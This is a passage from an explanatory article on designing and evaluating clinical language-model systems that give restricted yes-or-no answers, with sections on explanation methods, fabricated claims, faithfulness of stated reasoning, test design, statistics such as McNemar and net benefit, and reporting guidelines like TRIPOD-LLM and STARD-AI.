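| Psoriasis | "itchy red rash" | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Unchanged |
| Arthritis | "painful swelling in my joints" | 98.69% | 8.18% | Cervical spondylosis (39.01%) |
| Arthritis | "neck has been extremely stiff" | 98.69% | 98.02% | Unchanged |
| Malaria | "severe shaking chills" | 99.98% | 99.96% | Unchanged |

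The psoriasis result is easy to interpret. The model's answer depended almost entirely on the silvery scales, which is sensible. The arthritis result is more doubtful. Cervical spondylosis, or wear in the neck, is a reasonable diagnosis from what remained of the description, but the model gave almost the same probability (36.64%) to a drug reaction, which nothing in the description obviously suggests.

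No single clause made a difference of more than 0.02 percentage points in the malaria description or in a fourth description, about asthma. Each contained several signs of the disease, so the others were enough when one was missing.

SHAP deals with this by averaging a fact's effect over all combinations of the other facts. Suppose the woman's calf alone would raise her probability of a clot from 0.02 to 0.14, her pulse alone would do the same, and the two together would also give 0.14. Deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.14, so both appear irrelevant. With SHAP, the calf adds 0.12 when the pulse is absent and 0 when it is present, an average of 0.06. The pulse also gets 0.06, and the two add up to the whole rise of 0.12. Twenty facts have more than a million combinations, so software normally has to use a shortcut or an approximation.

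Even the simple version could help a doctor. If deleting the mention of the swollen calf lowers the woman's probability from 0.14 to 0.06, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" at a threshold of 0.10. A doctor who knows that the calf has been swollen since a knee operation then has a good reason to doubt the "yes".

The method is harder to apply to hospital records than to 31-word descriptions. A nurse's note and a referral letter may both mention the calf, so the program has to delete every mention. A model may also treat a record with no mention of the calf differently from one containing "both calves normal", so it may be worth testing both versions.

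### Quoting instead of writing

If a doctor wants to see evidence in words, the safest source is text that already exists. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on clinical guidelines. Software numbers the lines of a guideline, the model returns the numbers of the lines that answer a question, and the software prints those lines, so the user never sees a sentence written by the model. The line numbers are also a closed answer set, so a developer can use constrained decoding to block any number that doesn't exist.

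Three clinicians from the research team rated the answers to 96 questions about acute care. They judged 4.2% of the answers irrelevant and 62.5% "just right" in how much they included. Another 8.3% left out something minor, and none left out anything major. Too much text was more common, with minor additions in 22.9% and major ones in 6.2%. When the researchers instead asked the model to copy the smallest safe set of sentences, the answers became shorter, but 16.7% had a major omission.

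The excerpts get even longer with longer documents. On full national guidelines, the lines GPT-5 mini selected averaged 441 words, compared with 69 when it copied out sentences itself. Few doctors would read 441 words to check a single "yes". Ive and colleagues tested guidelines, not patient records, but records are often long and repetitive, so the same could easily happen with them.

A looser design lets the model write its own sentences and attach a quotation to each. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way on 222 invented questions about four US guidelines. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and a language model judged whether it supported the whole claim. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 70 judgments and mostly agreed with them.

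| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that their quotations fully support | Claims supported after a search for further quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models could quote accurately, but they often made claims that the quotations did not fully support. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised telling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The passage it quoted recommended discussing aspirin but did not mention week 12.

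The last column shows that the sections the model had read supported most of these details, but the model had not quoted the relevant text. About 15% of Claude Opus 5's claims still lacked full support after the search. A doctor who sees a genuine quotation beside each sentence could easily miss these claims, because the supported and unsupported parts are in the same sentence.

For a yes-or-no system, it seems better to print the answer and the copied lines with no sentences in between. The woman's doctor might see "yes", followed by "Left calf swollen" and "Pulse 110". Copied lines can still mislead, even though they cannot be fabricated. The model might pick "history of pulmonary embolism" from 2019 as if it were current, or leave out a line that suggests pneumonia. Printing the date of each line would help with outdated entries. To reduce omissions, the developer could have the model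 copy the best lines for and against the answer, much as the guided deferral system does with reasons.

### A separate model that words the result

In the fourth design, one program predicts and another explains. *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* (Wang, Jian and Wu, 2026) describes such a system for predicting poor pain control after abdominal surgery. Conventional classifiers, trained on 197 patients, calculate the risk. A second step estimates how much each fact contributed by shuffling its values between patients and measuring the change in the prediction. A language model then turns the patient's facts, the calculated risk and the contributions into a paragraph. The language model has no part in the prediction, so errors in its paragraph cannot change the calculated risk.

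Without the contributions, the language model has to guess why the classifier gave its answer. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model each intensive care patient's data and predicted risk of death, but not the contributions. In 13 of 14 cases, the explanation pointed in the same direction as the prediction. But in half of the cases, it mentioned none of the three facts that had influenced the classifier most.

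The researchers also tried a version that worked in four steps and applied clinical guidelines. Its score for use of guidelines rose from 0.14 to 0.76, but its overlap with the classifier's three main facts fell from 0.17 to 0.08. The explanations were medically better but described the classifier less accurately. These figures are rough because they come from only 14 cases, but the direction makes sense. A model with extensive information about why patients die will write about that unless it has something more specific to work from.

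Explanations based on the contributions can do much better. In *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system that gives such explanations, the facts they mentioned accounted for 94% of the total contribution. The explanations scored 0.81 for clinical interpretability, compared with 0.56 for the raw SHAP figures.

A language model given the correct figures behind a decision can still add false claims when it explains that decision. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five models explain to people why a classifier had turned them down, using data on credit, jobs and education. The prompts included the SHAP values of the three most important facts, yet the models still made plausible but false statements. When the prompts also disclosed attributes such as sex or race, the models explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. Medical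 records nearly always include age and sex, so a hospital should check its model's explanations for similar differences between groups.

Software can catch some of these errors. The method in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each fact's value from the text, along with its rank in importance and whether it raised or lowered the prediction. A program compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. This would catch "her swollen calf lowered the risk", but not "her calf swelled after a long flight" if the flight were invented, because the table doesn't list causes.

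### Training a model to explain its doubts

ConfiDx, a set of language models, gives a diagnosis and indicates whether the evidence is sufficient. To build it, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained four open models with 70 billion weights on about 17,000 hospital notes. The models learned four tasks together: naming the disease, explaining the diagnosis, indicating whether it is uncertain, and explaining the uncertainty.

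The researchers based "uncertain" on published diagnostic criteria. A note was complete if it contained the evidence the criteria require. They made half of the notes uncertain by hiding some of this evidence, and experts checked that the diagnosis still held. In the woman's case, an explanation of this kind might be that a clot is the most likely diagnosis but no scan has confirmed it. The doctor could work out what to do next from that explanation, which would be harder with only the word "unclear".

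| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing uncertainty | At most 5.7% | 59.4% to 65.8% |
| Explaining uncertainty | 1.7% on average | 21.4% to 24.5% |

Training also raised diagnostic accuracy by at least two thirds, from about 20%. The models were less accurate on six diseases they had not seen in training, correctly diagnosing 26% to 29% of cases. They became much better at recognizing uncertainty, but still explained it correctly in fewer than a quarter of cases. They may also do worse when evidence is missing for ordinary reasons, such as a test nobody ordered, than when researchers have removed it from a finished note.

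In a further test with 200 cases, clinicians made a diagnosis, received ConfiDx's response to it, and then reconsidered. Their diagnoses hardly improved, but one group recognized uncertainty 10.7% better and explained it 26.3% better than without help. ConfiDx usually disagreed with the clinicians' initial diagnoses when they were wrong (28 of 38) and rarely when they were right (14 of 162).

Zhou and colleagues left the effect of this training on hallucinations to future work. ConfiDx writes its explanations freely, so they can include a made-up finding that supports a diagnosis or list a test as missing when the record contains it.

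### Why a matching explanation may not be the cause

Developers often test an explanation by checking whether it agrees with the answer. This check is useful because a contradiction would confuse the doctor, but agreement is weak evidence that the explanation produced the answer. A language model that is given the answer first can write a paragraph in favour of a clot if the answer is "yes" or against one if it is "no", so an explanation can match an answer it did not cause.

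In the two-head model, the answer head computes its output from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates any explanation, so the explanation cannot influence the answer. The answer and explanation tend to agree because they come from the same hidden state and because the training data paired every label with an explanation that supported it.

*RFEval* (2026), a test of reasoning models, has two requirements for faithful reasoning. The first is that the reasoning and the answer take the same side. The second, the only one that tests whether the reasoning affects what the model writes next, is that inserting an opposing argument changes the model's later reasoning or its answer.

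Explanations often fail tests of this kind. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, six models answered 150 medical exam questions and listed the clinical facts behind each answer. When the researchers deleted those facts from the question one at a time, the answer changed only 23.3% of the time (21% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones). The paper suggests that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But as in the malaria example, an easy question may contain several clues that are each enough to answer it, so deleting one would not change the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) instead removed steps one at a time from the model's own reasoning on 486 medical questions, and the answer changed less than 2% of the time.

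Agreement between models isn't a much better check. In the same exam test, MiniMax and MedGemma chose the same answer 94% of the time but shared only about 9% of the facts they listed. A hospital that used one to confirm the other would usually get matching answers with largely different reasons.

Other evidence shows that written reasoning can drive an answer, at least when the model needs intermediate results to reach it. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) altered the internal calculations of Qwen3-4B at a written step and found that the answer changed to the one the altered step implied for 76.9% of steps. In a smaller model the share was 54.8%, and it fell to 30% on problems with six linked steps. Developers therefore have to measure whether the written reasoning drives the answer for a particular model and question.

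*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that an explanation can be correct and complete without having caused the answer. To test whether it did, the developer has to change something and see what happens. This is fairly easy when the explanation is a quotation. If the system prints "yes" with the line about the calf, the software can delete that line, run the model once more and show the doctor how far the probability of "yes" fell. A large fall would show that the line affected the answer.

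### How fabrication returns with each sentence

The software has to lift the restriction on tokens before the model can write even one sentence of explanation, and the risk of a false detail grows with each sentence.

The risk therefore grows with length. If each sentence has a probability q of containing a fabricated claim and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n sentences is:

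1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, about 20 of the thousand patients would get a fabricated claim with one sentence each, about 96 with five, and about 183 with ten. Real errors probably cluster, because one invention leads to another, so fewer patients might be affected, but each of them would get more false statements. Longer sentences also carry more risk. Zhang and colleagues found that the longer a claim was, the less likely its quotations were to support all of it.

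A hospital can limit fabricated claims by asking for fewer explanations. If the system writes five sentences only for the 116 patients with a "yes", about 11 of them would get a fabricated claim, compared with 96 patients if it explained every answer. The 884 patients with a "no", including the two whose clots the model missed, would then have no written reasons. For them, the software could copy lines from the record, which would give the doctor something to check without the model writing new sentences.

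## Testing a restricted model against a free-text one

To judge whether a yes-or-no restriction is worthwhile, a hospital has to know how the same model performs without it. A fair test runs one version of one model on the same patients' records and changes only the form of the answer. For the question about pulmonary embolism, the test could have five parts:

1. Free text: the model answers in its own words.
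2. Reasoning, then yes or no: the model writes a chain of thought, and the software restricts only the final answer.
3. Yes or no alone: the model answers at once.
4. A simple classifier: a conventional program, trained on labelled cases from the same hospital, answers for the same patients.
5. Clinicians: doctors diagnose the patients with each kind of output, or with none.

Free text lets a model reason before answering as well as explain its answer, so comparing it only with a bare yes or no changes two things at once. A third condition, in which the model reasons first and then answers yes or no, helps separate them. If accuracy is already lower in that condition than with free text, the answer format is the likely cause. If accuracy falls only when the model answers immediately, the model probably needed the reasoning.

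Comparison with the simple classifier shows whether the task needs a language model. Diagnosing Ahmed's 24 diseases apparently didn't need one, since programs that counted words did better than Clef-Flash.

The model's accuracy doesn't show what doctors do with its answers. To test that, researchers could randomly assign each doctor to one kind of output, as Spitzer and colleagues did with radiologists. They could also add a group that sees only "yes" or "no", which that trial lacked. No doctor should see the same patient twice, because they might remember the case. When the model reasons before answering, some doctors should see the reasoning and others only the final answer.

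### Scoring free text as yes or no

Researchers must convert free text to "yes" or "no" before they can compare it with the other outputs. "A clot is possible, and a scan would rule it out" could count as either. If every recommendation for a scan counts as "yes", a cautious model will find nearly all the clots but raise many false alarms. If only a stated diagnosis counts, it will miss more clots. The threshold of 0.10 in the running example is for deciding whether to scan, so counting a recommended scan as "yes" seems more sensible here. The researchers should write down their rule before they see any answers.

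Two people who don't know the scan results should then apply the rule independently and report how often they agree. If there are thousands of answers, a language model can sort them, as long as people check a sample. The researchers could also have the original model add a restricted "yes" or "no" after its free text, but that answer may contradict the text.

The two models may also differ in how readily they produce a "yes". If the free-text model gives a "yes" for 150 patients and the restricted model for 116, the free-text model might find more clots only because it gives more "yes" answers. Researchers can use a separate group of patients to set the restricted model's threshold so that it gives a "yes" about as often as the free-text model, and then compare the two on the test patients.

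### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some free-text answers will be refusals, and some replies in any condition may be unreadable. Leaving them out can reverse the result of the comparison. Suppose the free-text model refuses to answer for four of the 20 patients with clots and gives clear answers for the rest, 15 of them correct. Its score for these patients is 94% if the refusals are left out and 75% if they are counted as incorrect.

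| How the researchers count the four refusals | Sensitivity of free text |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Count them as wrong | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Count them as right | 19 of 20 (95%) |

The restricted model, with a sensitivity of 90%, looks worse than free text in two rows and much better in the third. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of a guide to reporting diagnostic tests, describes all three methods and the option of treating such results as a separate category. It advises researchers always to report how many there were and why. A separate category suits a hospital best, because a refusal normally sends the patient to a doctor and so leads to a review rather than a missed clot.

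Some benchmarks drop models that often stray from the required answer format. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which compared language models with conventional programs on hospital records, removed several from its tables for this reason. That is reasonable when ranking models, but in a test of answer formats it would hide one of the main advantages of constrained decoding: it always produces a readable answer.

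A strict restriction hides refusals. But the test uses the same patients for both models, so the researchers can look up what the restricted model answered for the four patients the free-text model refused to diagnose. If those answers are no better than guesses, the system needs a way to defer.

### Which measures apply to which output

Some measures apply to every condition and others only to some.

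| Measure | Free text | Reasoning, then yes or no | Yes or no alone | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed clots and false alarms | After scoring the text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUROC and calibration | From repeated runs or a stated percentage | From repeated runs | From the logits | From its scores |
| Fabricated claims | Yes | In the reasoning, even if nobody sees it | None possible if the question is about a disease | None possible |
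| Refusals | Yes | In the reasoning | Hidden | None |
| Doctors' final decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model restricted to yes-or-no answers has no room to fabricate claims, so a count of zero fabricated claims isn't evidence of how well it works. A paper that reports this count also has to report the numbers of missed clots and false alarms, which the restriction could have raised or lowered.

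### Grading fabrications by severity

A count of fabricated claims also gives a made-up page number the same weight as a made-up scan. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested how much this matters in orthodontics. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions. Of these, 45 included an invented item, such as a bracket system or a treatment protocol, so any detailed answer that accepted the item as real was wrong.

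They then graded each error in the 500 answers by what a clinician acting on it would do. One answer could contain errors of several grades.

| Possible effect | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a patient's treatment | A detailed account of a protocol that does not exist | 65 (13.0%) |
| Wastes time or money | The specifications of an imaginary bracket | 98 (19.6%) |
| Makes the answer harder to check | A citation that the databases do not contain | 420 (84.0%) |
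| Any of these | | 449 (89.8%) |

The total was about seven times the number that could change treatment. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3. The share with an error that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably. Llama wrote 10.8 citations per answer and Claude wrote 3.0, so the overall rate largely measured how much the models cite.

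Allaf and Ozcan chose the grades themselves, and no outside group has validated them. With other reasonable definitions, the total was between 2.1 and 7.9 times the number of serious errors. The total is also inflated because it includes 78 answers whose only fault was a citation that the software had failed to look up. Without those answers, the rate drops to 74.2%.

The 13% is not an estimate for ordinary use either. Errors that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a planted falsehood and in 1.8% of answers to other questions. Part of that gap comes from the scoring rules, which could count an invented protocol only if the question contained a planted falsehood.

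The same grades would work for pulmonary embolism. An invented angiogram could change treatment, an invented blood test could send a nurse looking for the result, and an invented journal article would make the answer harder to check. In the earlier example of five-sentence explanations, about 96 of the thousand patients got a fabricated claim. If the proportion were the same as in the orthodontic audit (65 of 449), about 14 of those 96 would get one that could change their treatment.

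Suppose the restricted model avoids all of these claims but misses two more clots than the free-text model. Counting only fabrications would show a drop from 96 to 0. It is more useful to compare the 14 potentially harmful claims, some of which doctors would notice, with the two additional missed clots, where the model's answer looks like any other "no".

Severity also matters for hidden reasoning. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians reviewed a sample of explanations. At least one clinician found a factual error or invention in 28.3% of the explanations for the 60 false alarms, but none found any in those for the 39 correct predictions. An invented illness can therefore accompany a false "yes" and may cause it, though this comparison can't show whether it does. The sample included only one missed case, which is too few to draw conclusions about missed cases.

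### When reviewers find no fabricated claims

Suppose reviewers read 300 free-text answers and find no fabricated claims. The true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the result only just rules out anything higher with 95% confidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of treatments, gives a shortcut called the rule of three, for samples of more than 30:

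upper limit = 3 / number of cases

For 300 answers, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%, which would mean up to 10 of 1,000 patients. The limit covers only the errors that reviewers can detect. If they notice half of all fabricated claims, the true rate could be 2%.

The same reasoning applies to missed clots, though there are far fewer of them to count. A model that missed none of the 20 clots could still have a true miss rate of about 14%. For the model that found 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 70% to 97%. A thousand patients are enough to estimate false alarms fairly well, but a hospital needs several times as many to find out whether a restriction causes missed clots.

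### When two conditions disagree

Because the conditions share the same patients, researchers can ignore everyone for whom both answers are right or both are wrong. Suppose that leaves 30 patients, and that reasoning first gives the right answer for 21 of them while answering at once gives it for 9. If neither condition were better, each of these patients would be like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

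p = 2 × [C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,9)] / 2³⁰ = 0.043

Here C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 30. The difference is barely statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A split of 20 to 10 would give a p-value of 0.099.

Testing several pairs of conditions makes a chance result more likely. Including free text gives three pairs, and if this p-value were the smallest of the three, a standard correction (the Holm adjustment) would triple it to 0.13. In the orthodontic audit, the most uneven pair of models had a p-value of 0.031, which rose to 0.313 after correction for ten pairs. Researchers should therefore name their main comparison before the test starts.

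Treating matched answers as unrelated can hide a difference between models. When Allaf and Ozcan compared all five models on errors that could change treatment, a test for matched answers gave a p-value of 0.040, while a test that treated the answers as unrelated gave 0.681.

The McNemar test counts every error equally, so a significant result can favour the more harmful condition. Suppose reasoning first avoids 21 false alarms, while answering at once finds two clots and avoids seven false alarms. If a missed clot is nine times as bad as a false alarm, answering at once prevents harm equal to 25 false alarms, compared with 21 for reasoning first. Researchers should at least run the test separately for patients with and without clots.

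### Net benefit

Net benefit combines missed clots and false alarms in one figure, using the ratio of harms that the threshold implies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of a trader who buys in one currency and sells in another. True positives are the income, false positives are the spending, and the threshold sets the exchange rate:

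net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 0.10, the exchange rate is 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one clot found. For the model in the table of 1,000 patients, the net benefit is 18/1,000 − (98/1,000) × (1/9), or about 0.007.

| Strategy | Clots found | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
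|---|---|---|---|
| Scan nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan everyone | 20 | 980 | −89 |
| Scan if the model answers "yes" | 18 | 98 | 7 |

Compared with scanning nobody, the model's result is as good as finding seven clots per thousand patients with no false alarms. Compared with scanning everyone, it is as good as avoiding 864 needless scans without missing a clot. The table should also have a row for doctors working without the model, because few hospitals scan everyone or nobody, and a model that beats both policies could still do worse than those doctors.

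Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, because doctors and patients weigh the harms differently. If a missed clot is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 20% and the same 116 "yes" answers have a net benefit of −6.5 per thousand, which is worse than scanning nobody. Net benefit falls to zero at a threshold of 15.5%, the positive predictive value of those answers. Unlike a system that answers only "yes" or "no", one that reports calibrated probabilities can switch to a different threshold.

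Net benefit works for all five parts of the test, including the doctors' final decisions. Applying it to those decisions may be the fairest way to compare the formats, because a fabricated angiogram that leads to a needless scan counts as a false positive, and an explanation that helps a doctor find a clot counts as a true positive. Net benefit leaves out smaller harms, such as the time a doctor spends looking for an invented citation.

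### Language models against conventional predictors

Many hospitals already use conventional programs to predict outcomes from their records, so a restricted language model has to outperform those programs as well as the same model answering in free text. Results vary with the type of record and the number of labelled cases.

Recent language models do well on written notes without training on the task. In *ClinicRealm*, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.908 when predicting deaths in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours. GatorTron, a smaller medical language model trained for this prediction, reached 0.880. But only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

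Programs trained on enough cases usually perform best on structured records, which consist of codes and measurements. The table gives AUROCs for predictions from such records.

| Study | Prediction | Language model without local training | Trained conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.860 (GPT-4o) | 0.943 (AdaCare) |
| Lee and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.926 (MedJev) | 0.902 (XGBoost) |
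| Lee and colleagues | Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 (MedJev) | 0.684 (XGBoost) |
| Lee and colleagues | Admission after emergency triage | 0.745 (MedJev) | 0.809 (XGBoost) |

AdaCare, a neural network designed for health records, was trained on 8,750 patients. When it was trained on only ten, its AUROC was 0.800, below GPT-4o's. In Lee and colleagues' study, XGBoost had at most 1,000 labelled cases to learn from. It clearly beat the language model at predicting admission after triage, which depends on how the hospital works as well as on how ill the patient is. The differences in predicting death and readmission were too small to be sure of. Lee and colleagues had also adapted MedJev on clinical notes from the hospital that supplied the test patients, which may have helped it. Without that adaptation, the original Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.899 at predicting death.

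Small or older language models do much worse. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026), an untrained Mistral-7B had AUROCs of 0.528 to 0.627 on four tasks, barely better than guessing on some of them. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) also found that untrained language models scored far below every trained program, and that chain of thought lowered their AUROC further.

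Language models can also summarise patients' histories for a separate classifier to be trained on, as in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025). Simpler programs that counted diagnoses and prescriptions had a higher AUROC than the classifier trained on summaries on five of eight tasks, and a lower one on the other three.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a language model comes out ahead, because any model looks better against a weak one. In an earlier version of *ClinicRealm*, Zhu and colleagues trained XGBoost on the full dataset, and it predicted deaths in hospital with an AUROC of only 0.646. XGBoost reached 0.902 in Lee and colleagues' study, which used records from the same hospital. The tasks were not identical, but the inputs probably explain much of the gap, since Zhu and colleagues supplied 17 vital signs and similar measurements while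 Lee and colleagues supplied counts and recent values of every recorded code.

For pulmonary embolism, a hospital with a thousand labelled patients has only 20 with clots to learn from, so a language model that hasn't been trained on the hospital's data could be competitive. However, a hospital has to run its own comparison, because these benchmarks mostly test predictions of deaths, readmissions and lengths of stay, and the best models of late 2026 are stronger than those in the table. Most of the benchmarks also emphasise AUROC, which doesn't show how many cases a system would miss at the threshold a hospital would use.

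### How a test can mislead

Even with the right conditions and measures, several mistakes can make a system look better than it is:

- Developers tune the system on the test patients. Ahmed chose the best version of Clef-Flash this way, and rewriting a prompt until it works on the test cases has the same effect. Prompts and thresholds should come from other patients.
- The test has too many sick patients. If half the patients had clots, 90% of the model's "yes" answers would be right, compared with 15.5% in the hospital.
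- Each condition has only one prompt. Murin found that rewording a prompt changes many answers, so a gap between free text and yes or no could come from the wording. Researchers should try several wordings of each.
- The record reveals the answer. *ClinicRealm* includes a task in which models read discharge summaries, written after the patient had died or recovered. The researchers deleted words such as "deceased", but DeepSeek-V3.1 still reached an AUROC of 0.979. They call this document classification, not prediction. A test for clots should cut off each record before the scan.
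- Only patients with a "yes" get a scan. The two missed clots would then count as correct answers, and sensitivity would appear to be 18 out of 18. Some patients with a "no" need a scan or a follow-up too.
- The systems answer different cases. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), most models answered 1,664 questions about patients' records, but some answered only 955 because they could not take in longer texts. Comparing overall scores would favour the models that skipped the long records if those were harder.

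Cases from public datasets carry a further risk, because a language model may have been trained on them. The hospital's own recent records are safer, and they also test how the system handles local abbreviations and forms.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Two checklists cover most of these problems. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 sub-items for medical studies of language models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an older checklist for diagnostic tests. The table shows what researchers should report under each.

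| Possible problem | TRIPOD-LLM | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on test patients | The data used to develop the prompts | Whether the researchers set thresholds in advance |
| Artificial prevalence | Numbers of patients with and without the outcome | Whether the disease is as common as among the intended patients |
| Reliance on one prompt | How the researchers designed and chose prompts, and how consistent the outputs were | Any analysis of how accuracy varies |
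| Refusals and unreadable answers | The model's original output and the processed version | How the researchers handled indeterminate results |

TRIPOD-LLM also calls for reporting the model's exact version and settings, such as the temperature, along with the qualifications of anyone who judges the answers and how closely the judges agree. STARD-AI calls for a table comparing the system's answers with the true diagnoses, like the one for the thousand patients, with confidence intervals.

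The TRIPOD-LLM checklist has an item on the types of error in generated text, which applies to tasks such as long answers and summaries but not to classification, which includes multiple-choice questions. A study of a model that reasons before answering "yes" or "no" could therefore follow the checklist without reporting fabricated claims in the reasoning. Researchers who compare such a model with a free-text one should apply the item to both.

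The guidelines cover reporting, not design, so a study can follow them and still use a test in which half the patients are ill, as long as it says so. Many studies don't follow the guidelines. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found that none had published its prompts in full and only one had cited TRIPOD-LLM. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies of kidney medicine, found that researchers often left out details of their prompts and seldom shared their code. Without the prompt, another hospital can't repeat the comparison or tell whether a difference came from the restriction or from the prompt's wording.
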